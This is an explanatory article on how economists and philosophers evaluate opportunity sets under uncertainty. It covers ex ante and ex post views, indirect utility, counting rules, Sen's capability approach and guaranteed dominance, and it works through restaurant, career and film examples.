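# Ex ante and ex post evaluation of opportunity sets

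## Opportunity sets, states and the two moments of evaluation

An opportunity set is the set of options from which a person will choose exactly one. Examples are the dishes a restaurant offers, the jobs open to a new graduate and the baskets of goods a household can afford. Decision theorists often call any such set a menu. Economists and philosophers compare opportunity sets when they ask whether a policy has widened people's choices, or whether two people began life with equal chances.

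The comparison is fairly simple when everyone knows what the person wants and which options she will find. It is harder when either is uncertain, as it usually is for choices some way off. One can then value the set before the uncertainty resolves (ex ante, Latin for "from before") or as it looks afterwards (ex post, "from after"). The two evaluations often differ over options that the person never takes.

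### Options, sets and indirect utility

An option can be a dish, a job or an entire way of life. Options are mutually exclusive, so a diner who may order both steak and chicken has a third option, the plate with both. Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979) studies choice among opportunity sets of this kind, where a person first chooses a set and later chooses one option from it.

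In economics the best-known opportunity set is the budget set, which contains every bundle of goods that a consumer can buy with her income at current prices. In *Freedom of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1987) observed that economists ordinarily value this set only by the bundle the consumer picks, so they would count her as equally well off if every other bundle were removed. Sen thought they took this too much for granted, and his case for valuing unchosen options does not depend on uncertainty.

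Economists usually evaluate an opportunity set by its indirect utility. A utility function assigns higher numbers to options the person prefers, and the indirect utility of a set is the utility of its best option. Suppose a graduate assigns 10 to engineering, 7 to teaching and 3 to clerical work. The set of all three jobs has an indirect utility of 10, as does a set with engineering alone, while a set with only teaching and clerical work has an indirect utility of 7. Adding an option can raise a set's indirect utility or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. Indirect utility therefore satisfies monotonicity, the principle that adding an option never makes a set worse.

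Monotonicity holds here because the graduate chooses for herself and knows what she wants. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, contrasts this with cases in which something else picks from the set. If an even lottery assigned the graduate her job, the three-job set would be worth the average, about 6.7, and removing the clerical job would raise it to 8.5. If a mortal enemy picked for her, the set would be worth 3. Such a set lists things that might happen to someone, which is why Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, treat choice under complete uncertainty and the ranking of opportunity sets as separate interpretations of the same formal problem.

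Sen applied the idea to lives rather than goods. In the capability approach, the framework he pioneered for judging how well people are doing, a functioning is something a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished, raising children or travelling. The capability set contains all the combinations of functionings open to that person. Combinations matter because someone may be able to hold a full-time job or nurse a sick parent all day, but not both. Ingrid Robeyns notes in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (2017) that Sen originally used "capability" for the whole set, whereas many later writers use it for each single opportunity. The term "capability set" avoids this ambiguity.

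Only real opportunities belong to the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the legal right to vote but no way of getting to the nearest polling station, 200 kilometres away, so voting is not in her capability set. A neighbour who could easily have voted but stayed at home has the capability to vote but not the functioning of voting.

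### The order of events

First, someone fixes the opportunity set, as when a diner books a table at a restaurant or a government adopts a policy that shapes what its citizens can do. Next, the uncertainty resolves. Last, the person chooses one option from the set, knowing everything that bears on the choice. A state is one way the uncertainty can resolve, and exactly one state occurs. Ex ante evaluation takes place before the uncertainty resolves, and ex post evaluation takes place after.

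A taste state fixes what the person prefers. The restaurant serves the same dishes whatever the diner turns out to be hungry for, and only her ranking of them is open. Foster models this with a collection of possible preference orderings, any one of which may be the person's own when the time comes to choose. She has to compare sets knowing the collection but not which ordering will apply. (Kreps proved that a person who likes to keep options open, in a sufficiently regular way, chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes.)

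An availability state fixes which options exist. In *A framework for expected capability sets*, Fayard, Rios Insua and Tsoukiàs take the perspective of a policy maker who must act without knowing which state of the world will follow. The policy and the state together determine the set from which each citizen chooses. In one of their examples, a town introduces a measure to improve its air. A major industrial accident could pollute the air in some districts for years, leaving residents there with a worse set of options than the same measure would have given them without the accident, even if their preferences did not change.

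Robeyns makes a similar point within the capability approach. On the standard definition, a person either has a capability or lacks it, which she finds too crude. A man and a woman of equal talent may both have the opportunity to succeed in a profession, even though bias makes the woman less likely to succeed. Robeyns calls the probability that a person can realise a capability the robustness of that capability.

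Taste and availability can be treated alike in the arithmetic, because an option that is no longer available works like one the person would never choose. The interpretation differs, since a traveller whose train is cancelled has lost an option, while one who no longer wants to make the trip could still take the train.

### A restaurant with two dishes

Ahn and Sarver (2021) explain Kreps's idea with the standard example of a diner who does not yet know whether she will want salad or steak, and who therefore prefers a restaurant that serves both. Suppose the options are steak and chicken instead. In state 1, which has probability 0.9, steak is worth 1 to her and chicken 0. In state 2, which has probability 0.1, these values are reversed. She books a restaurant today, learns tonight which state she is in, and then orders.

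| Set | Value in state 1 (probability 0.9) | Value in state 2 (probability 0.1) | Expected indirect utility | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {steak} | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {chicken} | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| {steak, chicken} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two middle columns give the indirect utility of each set in each state, and everything else follows from these numbers. The indirect utility of a set A in state s is V_s(A) = max u_s(x), where x ranges over the options in A and u_s is the person's utility function in that state.

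Expected indirect utility is their probability-weighted average, the sum of p_s × V_s(A), where p_s is the probability of state s. For the two-dish menu, that is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. One finds the best dish in each state before averaging, because the diner will know her appetite when she orders.

Foster considers what changes if the state is revealed earlier or later. If the diner knew her appetite before booking, she would have a single known preference and could evaluate menus by indirect utility. On a steak night, the steakhouse would then be as good as the restaurant with both dishes. If she instead had to order a week ahead, without knowing her appetite, she would choose steak, which has the higher expected value, 0.9. The two-dish menu would then be worth 0.9 to her, the same as the steakhouse. The chicken adds 0.1 only if she learns her appetite after booking and before ordering.

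The worst-case value of a set is the lowest indirect utility it gives in any state. Each one-dish menu scores 0, since its dish is worth nothing to the diner in one of the two states. The two-dish menu scores 1, since she can choose steak in state 1 and chicken in state 2. The worst-case value does not depend on the probabilities of the states. If the chance of a chicken night fell to one in a million, the expected value of {steak} would rise to 0.999999, but its worst-case value would still be 0.

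Fayard and colleagues give an example in which a single policy leads to an outcome worth 8, 3, 4 or 5.5, depending on which of four states occurs. The policy maker can count on at least 3 and hope for at most 8. If the four states were equally likely, the expected value would be 5.125, which no state produces. Likewise, the diner in the steakhouse example gets 1 or 0, never the expected value of 0.9.

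Guaranteed dominance uses the same columns but ranks the sets without assigning them numbers. Set A dominates set B if A is at least as good as B in every state, so that V_s(A) ≥ V_s(B) for all s, though the best option in A may differ from state to state. Foster calls this the effective freedom relation. The two-dish menu dominates both of the others. Guaranteed dominance does not rank {steak} against {chicken}, since each is better in one state. Their worst-case values tie at 0, but a small change can break this tie. If the value of steak in state 2 rises from 0 to 0.01, {steak} has the higher worst-case value, while guaranteed dominance still does not rank the two.

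The same pattern holds when states differ in which options are available. Suppose the diner's utility is always 1 for steak, 0.6 for chicken and 0 for going hungry, and the kitchen runs out of steak with probability 0.1. A menu with only steak then has an expected indirect utility of 0.9 and a worst-case value of 0. Adding chicken raises these values to 0.96 and 0.6, because she can eat it when there is no steak.

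### Two meanings of "ex post"

The diner with uncertain tastes has booked the restaurant that serves both dishes, and that evening she wants steak and eats it. The realised value of a set is its indirect utility in the state that actually occurs, which here is 1 for both {steak, chicken} and {steak}. Judged by realised value, the steakhouse would have served her just as well, and the option of chicken seems to have added nothing.

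Someone else might also value the sets ex post, state by state, and reach a different verdict. The two menus are equally good in state 1, but the menu with both dishes is better in state 2, so the chicken makes a difference to the set's value.

Two kinds of judgement are called "ex post", and they are easy to confuse because both use values as they stand once the diner knows her appetite. The first, called realised value, concerns a single state, and nobody can make it until that state has occurred. The second, which includes guaranteed dominance and worst-case value, covers all the states. The diner can make it ex ante, while she is still deciding where to book, and it involves no averaging over states.

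The meanings of "ex ante" and "ex post" vary in other fields too. In *Expected value under normative uncertainty*, Dietrich and Jabarian (2019) consider people who are unsure about both the facts and the right standard of evaluation. They find that expected value maximisation has ex ante and ex post versions, which differ in the perspective from which one takes the expectation. With opportunity sets, one must also say whether "ex post" refers to the state that occurred or to all states.

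Sen also distinguishes the extent of a person's freedom from its importance to her well-being, and both from its weight in judging the social good. The chicken could enlarge the diner's freedom on a night when it does nothing for her well-being, so denying that it benefits her does not refute the claim that it makes her freer.

For a diner who ends up eating steak, the value of also having chicken on the menu is the value of {steak, chicken} minus the value of {steak}. This difference is 0 by realised value, 0.1 by expected indirect utility and 1 by worst-case value. Anyone who answers 0 has to explain why she was right to go out of her way for the longer menu, as she surely was if the detour took little effort. If the answer is 0.1 or 1, we need to explain what she gained from a dish she didn't eat. A householder whose house never burns down can ask the same question about her insurance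 premiums. Foster suggests that an unchosen option can provide insurance or flexibility before the uncertainty resolves.

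## Unchosen options when the preference is known

Suppose a shopper has £20 to spend on bread and cheese, knows the prices and her own tastes, and will buy two loaves and some cheddar. With no uncertainty, there is only one state, so expected indirect utility and worst-case value both equal indirect utility. By any of these measures, she would do just as well if the shop offered only that basket for the same £20. Anyone who thinks she would lose something needs a reason other than insurance or flexibility, because she will never need either.

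### Fasting and starving

The shopper could have bought many things and now can buy only one, so she has less freedom, whether or not her life is any worse. People sometimes reason that her freedom has not changed because her purchase has not, but Sen calls this a non sequitur.

Sen also claims, more controversially, that the loss may matter in itself. Freedom has instrumental value when it helps a person get something else, and intrinsic value when it is worth having for its own sake. Economists have disagreed about this within both the right and the left. Milton Friedman defended free markets mainly by what they produce, while James Buchanan, who also championed them, doubted that anyone could give a general instrumental defence of democratic procedures. Among socialists, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner justified individual choice by how it affects the allocation of resources, whereas Marx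 valued a life in which one could hunt in the morning and fish in the afternoon without becoming a hunter or a fisherman.

Sen's best-known example concerns two people who eat nothing. One has food and refuses it, perhaps for religious reasons, and the other has none. They are equally undernourished, but the first is fasting and the second is starving. If someone took away the first person's food, she would still eat nothing but could no longer fast. She would lose something that matters to her, even though everyone knew she would not eat the food.

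Fasting is a good counterexample to the view that unchosen options never matter, because the preference is fixed and the choice is certain. It is less clear how far the example generalises, since fasting consists of refusing food but buying cheddar does not consist of refusing brie. Sen argues more broadly that choosing may itself be a valuable functioning. That would apply to the shopper too, though it does not establish how much she loses when brie is no longer available.

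Unchosen options can also change what a person picks. Sen might read *The Times* when he could read any newspaper, but prefer to read no paper at all if the government banned all the others. Few people would call him irrational, though this would violate contraction consistency, a standard condition of rational choice under which someone who picks an option from a large set also picks it from any smaller set that still contains it.

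### Writing the alternatives into the outcome

Sen suggests a way to keep the familiar method of valuing a set by its best option. He describes the outcome as "choosing x from the set S", written x/S, rather than just as x. He calls functionings described this way "refined". Fasting is then "not eating, when one could have eaten", and starving is "not eating, when one could not".

Suppose the fasting person assigns 5 to eating, 8 to fasting and 0 to starving. With food in the house, her best refined option is fasting, so her set is worth 8. Without food, her only option is starving, so her set is worth 0. If we described both outcomes simply as "not eating", the two sets would have the same value.

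Sen himself notes that this turns the value of the set back into the value of an outcome, which he seemed to be arguing against, but he is not troubled by it. He regards treating choice as a functioning and writing the alternatives into the description as two ways of recording the same concern, which differ mostly in form.

However, this refinement makes contraction consistency impossible to violate, because x/S and x/T are different outcomes whenever S and T differ. In Sen's words, the condition now "demands nothing at all". One can also reproduce any ranking of sets by assigning suitable numbers to the refined outcomes, including a ranking on which extra options are worthless or harmful. Refinement therefore allows unchosen options to have value, but does not determine which of them count or how much.

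### Counting the options

In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu examined an answer that ignores preferences altogether, on which a set offers more freedom the more options it contains. They derived this counting rule from three axioms, which Foster labels as follows:

- Simple anonymity: all sets with exactly one option offer the same freedom.
- Simple strict monotonicity: a set of two options offers more freedom than either option on its own.
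- Simple independence: adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, does not change how they rank.

By anonymity, {train} and {bus} tie. By independence, adding the car to both preserves the tie, so {train, car} ties with {bus, car}. Likewise, {car} ties with {bicycle}, and adding the bus to both shows that {bus, car} ties with {bus, bicycle}. So {train, car} ties with {bus, bicycle}, although the two sets share no options. Repeating the argument shows that any two sets of the same size tie.

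Next, {train, bus} offers more freedom than {bus}, and adding the car to both sets preserves the ranking, so {train, bus, car} offers more freedom than {bus, car}. Adding an option always increases freedom. To compare a set of five options with a set of three others, pick any three of the five. Those three offer as much freedom as the smaller set, and the remaining two give the larger set more. The argument doesn't depend on what the options are.

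Foster weakened the axioms one at a time to see which of them mattered most. If the axioms require only that an extra option not reduce freedom, they allow just one other ranking, on which all sets are equally free. If independence also covers only adding options, not removing them, the axioms allow counting up to a ceiling, beyond which further options make no difference. Quality still plays no part in these rankings, so Foster concludes that anonymity is the crucial assumption. Anonymity is reasonable if we know nothing about the options, but if we know the person's preference, as we do here, we need a reason to ignore it.

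Several examples illustrate the objections to counting options. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, point out that counting ranks a set containing only a rotten apple equal to a set containing only a good one. Pattanaik and Xu themselves worried that, for a traveller who already has a blue car, gaining a red car counts as much as gaining a train. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, compare ten ways of walking to work with one way of walking and one of cycling, and counting favours the ten walks. Counting also fails for most budget sets, since a shopper who can buy any quantity of cheese within her budget has infinitely many bundles, whether she is rich or poor.

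A separate argument for counting does not use these axioms. Hardly anyone disputes that a set offers at least as much freedom as another if it contains all of the other's options. This ranking, called set inclusion, leaves most pairs unranked, such as {train} and {bus, car}. In *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2023) ask which ranking that covers every pair of sets comes closest to it.

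Nishimura and Ok measure how close a ranking is to inclusion by comparing the choices the two produce. Given any collection of sets, a ranking selects those that no other set in the collection beats. From {train} and {bus, car}, inclusion selects both, since neither beats the other, while counting selects only {bus, car}, which is one discrepancy. Nishimura and Ok add up the discrepancies over every possible collection and prove that counting has the smallest total of any complete ranking. Counting is a natural candidate because it gives the same order as repeatedly removing the sets that are unbeaten under inclusion. The full set is removed first, then all the sets that lack one option, then all those that lack two, and so on.

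The theorem makes counting options a sensible default for someone who must rank every pair of sets and knows only which sets contain which. It does not help in the apple example, because inclusion ignores the quality of the options.

### Counting what a person can bring about

Economists also use counting to study mechanisms, which are procedures that turn people's reported preferences into an outcome, such as a vote or the assignment of pupils to schools. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, consider mechanisms in which nobody gains by misreporting. They measure a person's freedom by the size of her menu, which is the set of outcomes she can bring about by changing her own report while everyone else's stays the same.

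If three people take turns picking one of three objects, the first has a menu of three, the second a menu of two and the last a menu of one. In a yes-or-no vote, a voter has a menu of two if her vote decides the result and one if it does not. Her expected menu size is therefore 1 plus the probability that she is decisive. The usual indices of voting power measure this probability.

Basteck and Lojkine partly avoid the problem of duplicates by treating two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. The red car and the blue car would then count as one outcome only if she could not possibly care about colour.

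If a person is equally likely to have any ranking of the outcomes, a larger menu gives her a better chance of an outcome she ranks highly. In the example, the person who picks first has a chance of 1 of getting her favourite object, the next has a chance of 2/3, and the last has a chance of 1/3. This is a good reason to care about the number of options, but it depends on not knowing what the person wants. If we know that the last person's favourite is the object left over, she does as well with a menu of one as with a menu of three.

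### Rankings that combine number and quality

Several authors have tried to combine the plausible parts of counting and indirect utility. Walter Bossert, with Pattanaik and Xu, studied three combinations, which Foster sets out. The first compares the best option in each set and uses the number of options only to break ties. The second compares the number of options and uses the best option to break ties. The third, the most cautious, ranks two sets only when the two criteria do not conflict. The table applies all three to the graduate who prefers engineering to teaching and teaching to clerical work.

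| Comparison | Indirect utility | Counting | Quality, then number | Number, then quality | Only without conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {engineering} or {teaching, clerical} | {engineering} | {teaching, clerical} | {engineering} | {teaching, clerical} | unranked |
| {engineering, clerical} or {engineering} | tie | {engineering, clerical} | {engineering, clerical} | {engineering, clerical} | {engineering, clerical} |
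| {engineering} or {teaching} | {engineering} | tie | {engineering} | {engineering} | {engineering} |

All three combinations handle the apples correctly when each is the only option. But under all three, the clerical job also adds something to engineering, although the graduate will never take it. The same would be true of a rotten apple next to a good one or a second car in a different colour.

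Averaging the two criteria, quality and number of options, creates another difficulty, because adding the same option to two sets can reverse their ranking. Foster measures the quality of a set by how many alternatives its best option beats or equals. Suppose one set scores 7 for quality and has 3 options, for an average of 5, and another scores 5 and has 4 options, for an average of 4.5. If we add to both an option that beats or equals eight alternatives, the averages become 6 and 6.5, and the second set now ranks higher.

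Fayard and colleagues take a different approach, designed for capability sets. Each option is a list of scores on several functionings, such as health and mobility. An option that is no better than another on any functioning adds nothing, which disposes of the rotten apple. Their measure covers every combination of scores that the person could reach or exceed on all functionings at once. It adds up the value of all those combinations, after applying a function φ that reflects how she feels about freedom:

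Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da, taken over all combinations a that some option in A equals or exceeds,

where v(a) is the value she places on combination a.

Their example has two functionings, and v is the sum of the scores. Set A has the single option (10, 3). Set B has eight options, (1, 8), (2, 7) and so on to (8, 1). Set C has (2, 10) and (5, 5). For A, the combinations fill a 10 by 3 rectangle, and integrating v over it gives 195.

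| Set | Value of best option | Φ with φ = v | Φ with φ = v² | Φ with φ = √v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 195 | 1,540 | 74.0 |
| B | 9 | 204 | 1,302 | 84.0 |
| C | 12 | 210 | 1,476 | 83.5 |

This measure gives unchosen options value even when the preference is known. Someone with set C will always choose (2, 10), yet (5, 5) accounts for 90 of C's 210 points. Near-duplicates add little, so adding (5.1, 4.9) to C raises its score by less than 4, while adding (10, 3) raises it by 135.

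The ranking depends heavily on the choice of φ, however, as each of the three sets ranks first under one of the functions. Squaring gives more weight to the best combinations and ranks set A first, although A offers no choice. The square root favours a balanced spread. Fayard and colleagues leave it to future work to find out which function a given person would endorse. The measure also has difficulty with fasting. Not eating is worse for nutrition than eating, so the option to fast adds nothing unless the list of functionings includes something like religious observance.

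### What people say about hospital plans

Whether people value options beyond the best one is partly an empirical question. Ferreira and colleagues surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, including Brazil, China, France, Turkey and the United States. Respondents read about two identical men, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who each need a minor operation and four days in hospital. Their insurance plans cover different hospitals, all of which provide equally good surgery. Each hospital has percentage ratings for staff and comfort. In each of 15 comparisons, respondents said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and which man had the better plan, all things considered.

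The table shows five of the comparisons. Each hospital appears as its staff rating followed by its comfort rating.

| Plan A | Plan B | More freedom: A / B / same (%) | Better plan: A / B / same (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/80 | 60/60 | 42 / 3 / 55 | 87 / 3 / 11 |
| 70/90, 71/89 | the same two and 68/88 | 9 / 67 / 24 | 15 / 41 / 45 |
| 70/90, 71/89 | the same two and 20/30 | 15 / 55 / 30 | 28 / 25 / 48 |
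| 80/75, 95/95 | the same two and 71/89 | 8 / 68 / 24 | 11 / 25 / 64 |
| 70/70, 50/71, 72/65 | 81/92 | 69 / 24 / 8 | 16 / 73 / 12 |

Ferreira and colleagues matched each person's answers to the closest of 23 rules, allowing for random mistakes. When asked about freedom, about 68% of people fitted a rule based mainly on the number of options, and 11% fitted one based on the best option. More than half called the two one-hospital plans in the first row equally free, as simple anonymity implies. When asked which plan was better, 16% fitted a rule based on number and 37% fitted one based on the best option. So people seem to separate the extent of freedom from its value, much as Sen recommends.

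But respondents still gave extra freedom some value. Ferreira and colleagues looked at cases in which a respondent thought one man had more freedom but the other's best hospital was at least as good. They took a preference for the freer man's plan in such a case as a sign that the respondent valued freedom intrinsically. Respondents showed this preference in 48% of these cases, and 85% showed it at least once. A third showed it at least once even though they thought the other man's best hospital was strictly better. The pattern was similar in all ten countries.

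A taste for flexibility cannot explain all of this. In rows two to four, the added hospital is worse on both ratings than one already in the plan, so no reasonable change of taste would lead anyone to choose it.

The 48% figure probably overstates the effect, because it includes people who thought the *shorter* plan offered more freedom and was better. With the 20/30 hospital, about 1,660 answers counted as valuing freedom, but only about 1,200 respondents rated the longer plan higher, so at least 450 of those answers must have favoured the shorter plan. A safer measure is the share of people who thought the useless hospital improved the plan, which was 41% in the second row and 25% in the third and fourth. These shares are still well above the 3% who preferred the 60/60 hospital to the 80/80 one, presumably by mistake.

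The respondents also had nothing at stake, because they were judging hypothetical plans for other people. Some may have assumed that a longer list meant a hospital closer to home, though Ferreira and colleagues think this is unlikely for a hospital rated 20/30. They also mention a laboratory experiment by Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux in which participants valued a menu less than its best option alone, perhaps because they feared choosing badly.

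### Why would an untaken option matter?

The survey suggests that a sizeable minority see value in options that nobody will take, but it does not show where that value comes from. Foster raises this question using the example of Jill, a graduate who will certainly become a civil engineer. If her preference is fixed and anyone can predict her choice, why should other careers be worth anything to her?

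Sen's arguments give two possible reasons why Jill's unchosen options matter. She may value the activity of choosing, or engineering may mean more to her because she turned down teaching for it. Foster adds that it matters how a set came to be small. If Jill's society had barred her from most careers because it thought them unsuitable for women, we might judge her situation differently even if she ended up in the same job. But we would then be objecting to what her society did, and we would not object in the same way if the other careers had disappeared by chance. None of this explains why a patient who is certain to go to a good hospital gains from being able to go to a bad one.

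Foster's own approach drops the assumption of certainty. Suppose that Jill, when asked, thinks she might prefer teaching after all. Then she might choose it, which gives her an ordinary reason to want it on the list.

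## Guaranteed dominance: at least as good in every state

Jill doesn't yet know whether she will want to be an engineer or a teacher. She can already tell that a list with both careers will be at least as good for her as a list with only engineering, because it is equally good if she wants engineering and better if she wants to teach. She doesn't need to know how likely she is to want each career, or how much more she would enjoy one than the other. Guaranteed dominance extends this reasoning to any two sets.

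### Two definitions of one relation

Kreps defined the relation using only a person's ranking of menus. Menu A dominates menu B if the person considers the combined menu, written A ∪ B, no better than A alone. For example, a steakhouse's menu dominates a café's if a diner considers a restaurant serving everything on both menus no better than one serving only the steakhouse's menu.

Foster instead starts from the list of preferences the person may turn out to have, and requires A's indirect utility to be at least as high as B's under each.

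The two definitions agree because the best option in A ∪ B is either the best option in A or the best option in B. In each state s, V_s(A ∪ B) is therefore the larger of V_s(A) and V_s(B). If V_s(A) ≥ V_s(B) in every state, the combined set is always worth the same as A, so adding B brings no gain. If V_s(B) > V_s(A) in even one state, the combined set is better than A in that state and no worse in the others. Adding B then brings a gain, provided the person cares about doing better in any single state.

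This argument takes the list of preferences as given, whereas Kreps had only the ranking of menus. He needed that ranking to satisfy two conditions, one of which is monotonicity. Nehring and Puppe (1999), in *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, state the other in a convenient form: an option that improves a menu also improves any smaller menu contained in that one. If fish improves a menu of steak and chicken, it must improve a menu of steak alone, because on a night when fish is preferred to both dishes, it is preferred to steak.

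Kreps proved that these two conditions are enough. For any ranking that meets them, there is a list of possible preferences such that enlarging a menu improves it exactly when doing so raises indirect utility under at least one of those preferences. One can therefore derive the same relation from choices between menus or from possible preferences.

### The effective opportunity set

Foster also turns guaranteed dominance into a comparison of ordinary sets. The effective opportunity set of A, written D(A), contains every option y such that, in each state, A has some option at least as good as y, though not necessarily the same one each time. D(A) includes all of A's own options. It may also include options the person cannot choose, but adding them to A would not make the person better off in any state.

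An option belongs to D(A) if and only if, under each possible preference, A contains an option that is at least as good.

A dominates B exactly when D(A) contains D(B). The proof has two halves:

- Suppose A dominates B, and let y be any option in D(B). In every state, u_s(y) ≤ V_s(B) ≤ V_s(A), so A also matches y in every state. Hence y is in D(A).
- Suppose instead that D(A) contains D(B). Every option in B is in D(B), and therefore in D(A), so A matches it in every state. That includes whichever option in B is best in each state, so V_s(B) ≤ V_s(A) for all s, and A dominates B.

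It follows that two sets are equally good in every state exactly when they have the same effective set. In particular, A is as good as D(A) in every state, although D(A) may be much larger.

Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, study such constructions in general, as closure operators. A closure operator assigns to each set a set that contains it. Applying it a second time changes nothing, and enlarging the original set never shrinks the result. Computer scientists can use the same operators to sort data into classes. Applied to menus, the operator groups together those that the person has no reason to tell apart. For example, a shopper who wants one particular camera regards every shop that stocks it as equivalent.

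Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique show that one can build any closure operator from simple ones, each of which describes a person with a single known preference. They measure the complexity of an operator by how many simple ones it takes. For menus, this is the number of different preferences needed to explain someone's wish to keep her options open.

### A film for either mood

Foster illustrates the relation with Kamala, a Bollywood enthusiast. In a dance mood, she values a film by its number of dance scenes minus its number of fight scenes. In a fight mood, she values it by fight scenes minus dance scenes. Film w is worth 5 in a dance mood and −5 in a fight mood, y is worth 0 in both, and z is worth −3 and 3. Film x lies between w and y, say at 2 and −2.

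Kamala must choose a set of films now, perhaps by booking a cinema with several screens, and then choose one film from it once she knows her mood. The table gives the indirect utility of several sets in each mood.

| Set | Dance mood | Fight mood | Effective opportunity set |
|---|---|---|---|
| {w} | 5 | −5 | {w} |
| {y} | 0 | 0 | {y} |
| {z} | −3 | 3 | {z} |
| {x, y} | 2 | 0 | {x, y} |
| {w, y} | 5 | 0 | {w, x, y} |
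| {w, z} | 5 | 3 | {w, x, y, z} |
| {w, y, z} | 5 | 3 | {w, x, y, z} |

Kamala ranks the films in one order when she is in a dance mood and in the reverse order when she is in a fight mood, so guaranteed dominance does not rank any two single films. It does rank many larger sets. For example, {w, z} dominates {x, y}, although the sets are the same size and share no films.

From either {w, z} or {w, y, z}, Kamala will watch w in a dance mood, which is worth 5, and z in a fight mood, which is worth 3. Adding y to {w, z} therefore doesn't change the set's value in either mood. In this example, the same is true of adding any film that lies between a set's most dance-heavy film and its most fight-heavy one.

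But y would improve {w}, because it raises the value in a fight mood from −5 to 0. An option's contribution depends on what the set already contains, so guaranteed dominance violates the independence axiom that Pattanaik and Xu used to derive counting. For example, {x, z} is strictly better than {y, z}, since x is the better dance film. If we add w to both sets, they tie, because Kamala would choose w over either x or y in a dance mood.

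Foster also shows that combining two unranked sets always produces a set strictly better than either. If neither {w} nor {y} dominates the other, each is better in some state, so {w, y} improves on both. For example, if Jill cannot rank engineering against teaching, having both options gives her more effective freedom than having only one.

### From one preference to every preference

The number of sets the relation can compare depends on how much the possible preferences differ. The table shows the effective sets of the graduate from the earlier examples in three cases: when she certainly prefers engineering to teaching and teaching to clerical work; when she may rank either engineering or teaching first but always ranks clerical work last; and when she may rank the three jobs in any order.

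| Set | One known preference | Engineering or teaching first, clerical work last | Any ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| {clerical} | {clerical} | {clerical} | {clerical} |
| {teaching} | {teaching, clerical} | {teaching, clerical} | {teaching} |
| {engineering} | all three | {engineering, clerical} | {engineering} |
| {teaching, clerical} | {teaching, clerical} | {teaching, clerical} | {teaching, clerical} |
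| {engineering, clerical} | all three | {engineering, clerical} | {engineering, clerical} |
| {engineering, teaching} | all three | all three | {engineering, teaching} |
| all three | all three | all three | all three |

With one known preference, D(A) contains every option no better than A's best option. For any two such effective sets, one contains the other, so guaranteed dominance ranks all 21 pairs of different sets. The resulting ranking is the same as the ranking by indirect utility.

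If every ranking is possible, D(A) is A. For any job outside A, some possible preference ranks that job above everything in A, so A does not match it in every state. A then dominates B only if A contains B, which is the ranking by set inclusion, and 9 of the 21 pairs remain unranked. In the intermediate case, 4 pairs remain unranked, each between a list with engineering but not teaching and a list with teaching but not engineering.

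Sen's example shows that limited agreement among possible preferences can settle many comparisons between sets. It has three good options, "great", "terrific" and "wonderful", and three bad ones, "bad", "awful" and "dismal". Every possible preference ranks each good option above each bad one, but preferences may order the options within each group in any way. A set with any good option therefore beats a set with none, however many bad options that set has. If both sets contain good options, the bad ones make no difference, and one set dominates the other when it includes all the other's good options.

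Suppose the diner maximises expected utility, so she values a lottery by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. A coin toss between steak and chicken is then never better for her than whichever dish she prefers. The menu {steak, chicken} therefore effectively contains the coin toss, whichever expected-utility preference she has. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique trace a well-known model of menu choice to this idea. The model's key axiom is that people are indifferent between a menu and the same menu with all lotteries over its dishes added.

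*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) uses a similar relation for menus that already include their mixtures. One menu dominates another if every expected-utility maximiser who knows her own utility would strictly prefer it, and the dominating menu always contains the other. Here the different preferences belong to different people, so guaranteed dominance can also describe a planner's choice of one menu for a varied population. A canteen that serves both steak and chicken is at least as good for every diner as one that serves only steak.

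### Choosing before the mood is known

Under guaranteed dominance, the option in A that is at least as good as everything in B can differ from state to state. In *Rationality and Freedom* (2002), Sen proposed a stricter test, which Foster examines in detail. A passes if a single option in A is at least as good as every option in B in every state.

Any set that passes Sen's test against another also dominates it, but a set can dominate another without passing the test. For example, {w, z} dominates {x, y} because Kamala can watch w in one mood and z in the other. No single film in {w, z} is at least as good as both x and y in both moods, so Sen's test does not rank these sets.

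Strangely, a menu can also fail Sen's test against itself. The menu {steak, chicken} does, because neither dish is at least as good as both dishes in both states. In the example with great, terrific and wonderful options, the set of all three fails against a set with only two of them.

These results seem less strange if the diner has to order before she knows her appetite. The case for guaranteed dominance relied on her choosing different dishes in different states, which she can no longer do. A passes Sen's test if she could order one dish from it now and never wish she had something from B instead.

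Sen concludes that the right ranking depends on when a person learns her preference. Guaranteed dominance suits someone who learns it after choosing a set but before choosing an option from it. If she learns it only after both choices, Sen favours his own test. For example, someone who must choose a specialised degree at eighteen, and finds out at twenty-five what work she enjoys, gains much less from a long list of careers than someone who can wait to choose until she knows.

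Whether adding film y improves Kamala's set of options can depend on when she has to choose. If she has to buy her ticket before she knows her mood, w could leave her with −5 and z with −3, while y gives her 0 for certain. If she is cautious and chooses the film whose worst outcome is best, she picks z from {w, z} but y from {w, y, z}. Adding y then makes the set better for her, even though she would never have watched y after learning her mood.

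With the late timing, guaranteed dominance can even give the wrong answer for Kamala. {w, z} strictly dominates {y}, because it is worth 5 and 3 in the two states, while {y} is worth 0 in both. But if she must commit to a film in advance, the highest payoff she can guarantee from {w, z} is −3, so she would rather have {y}, which guarantees 0.

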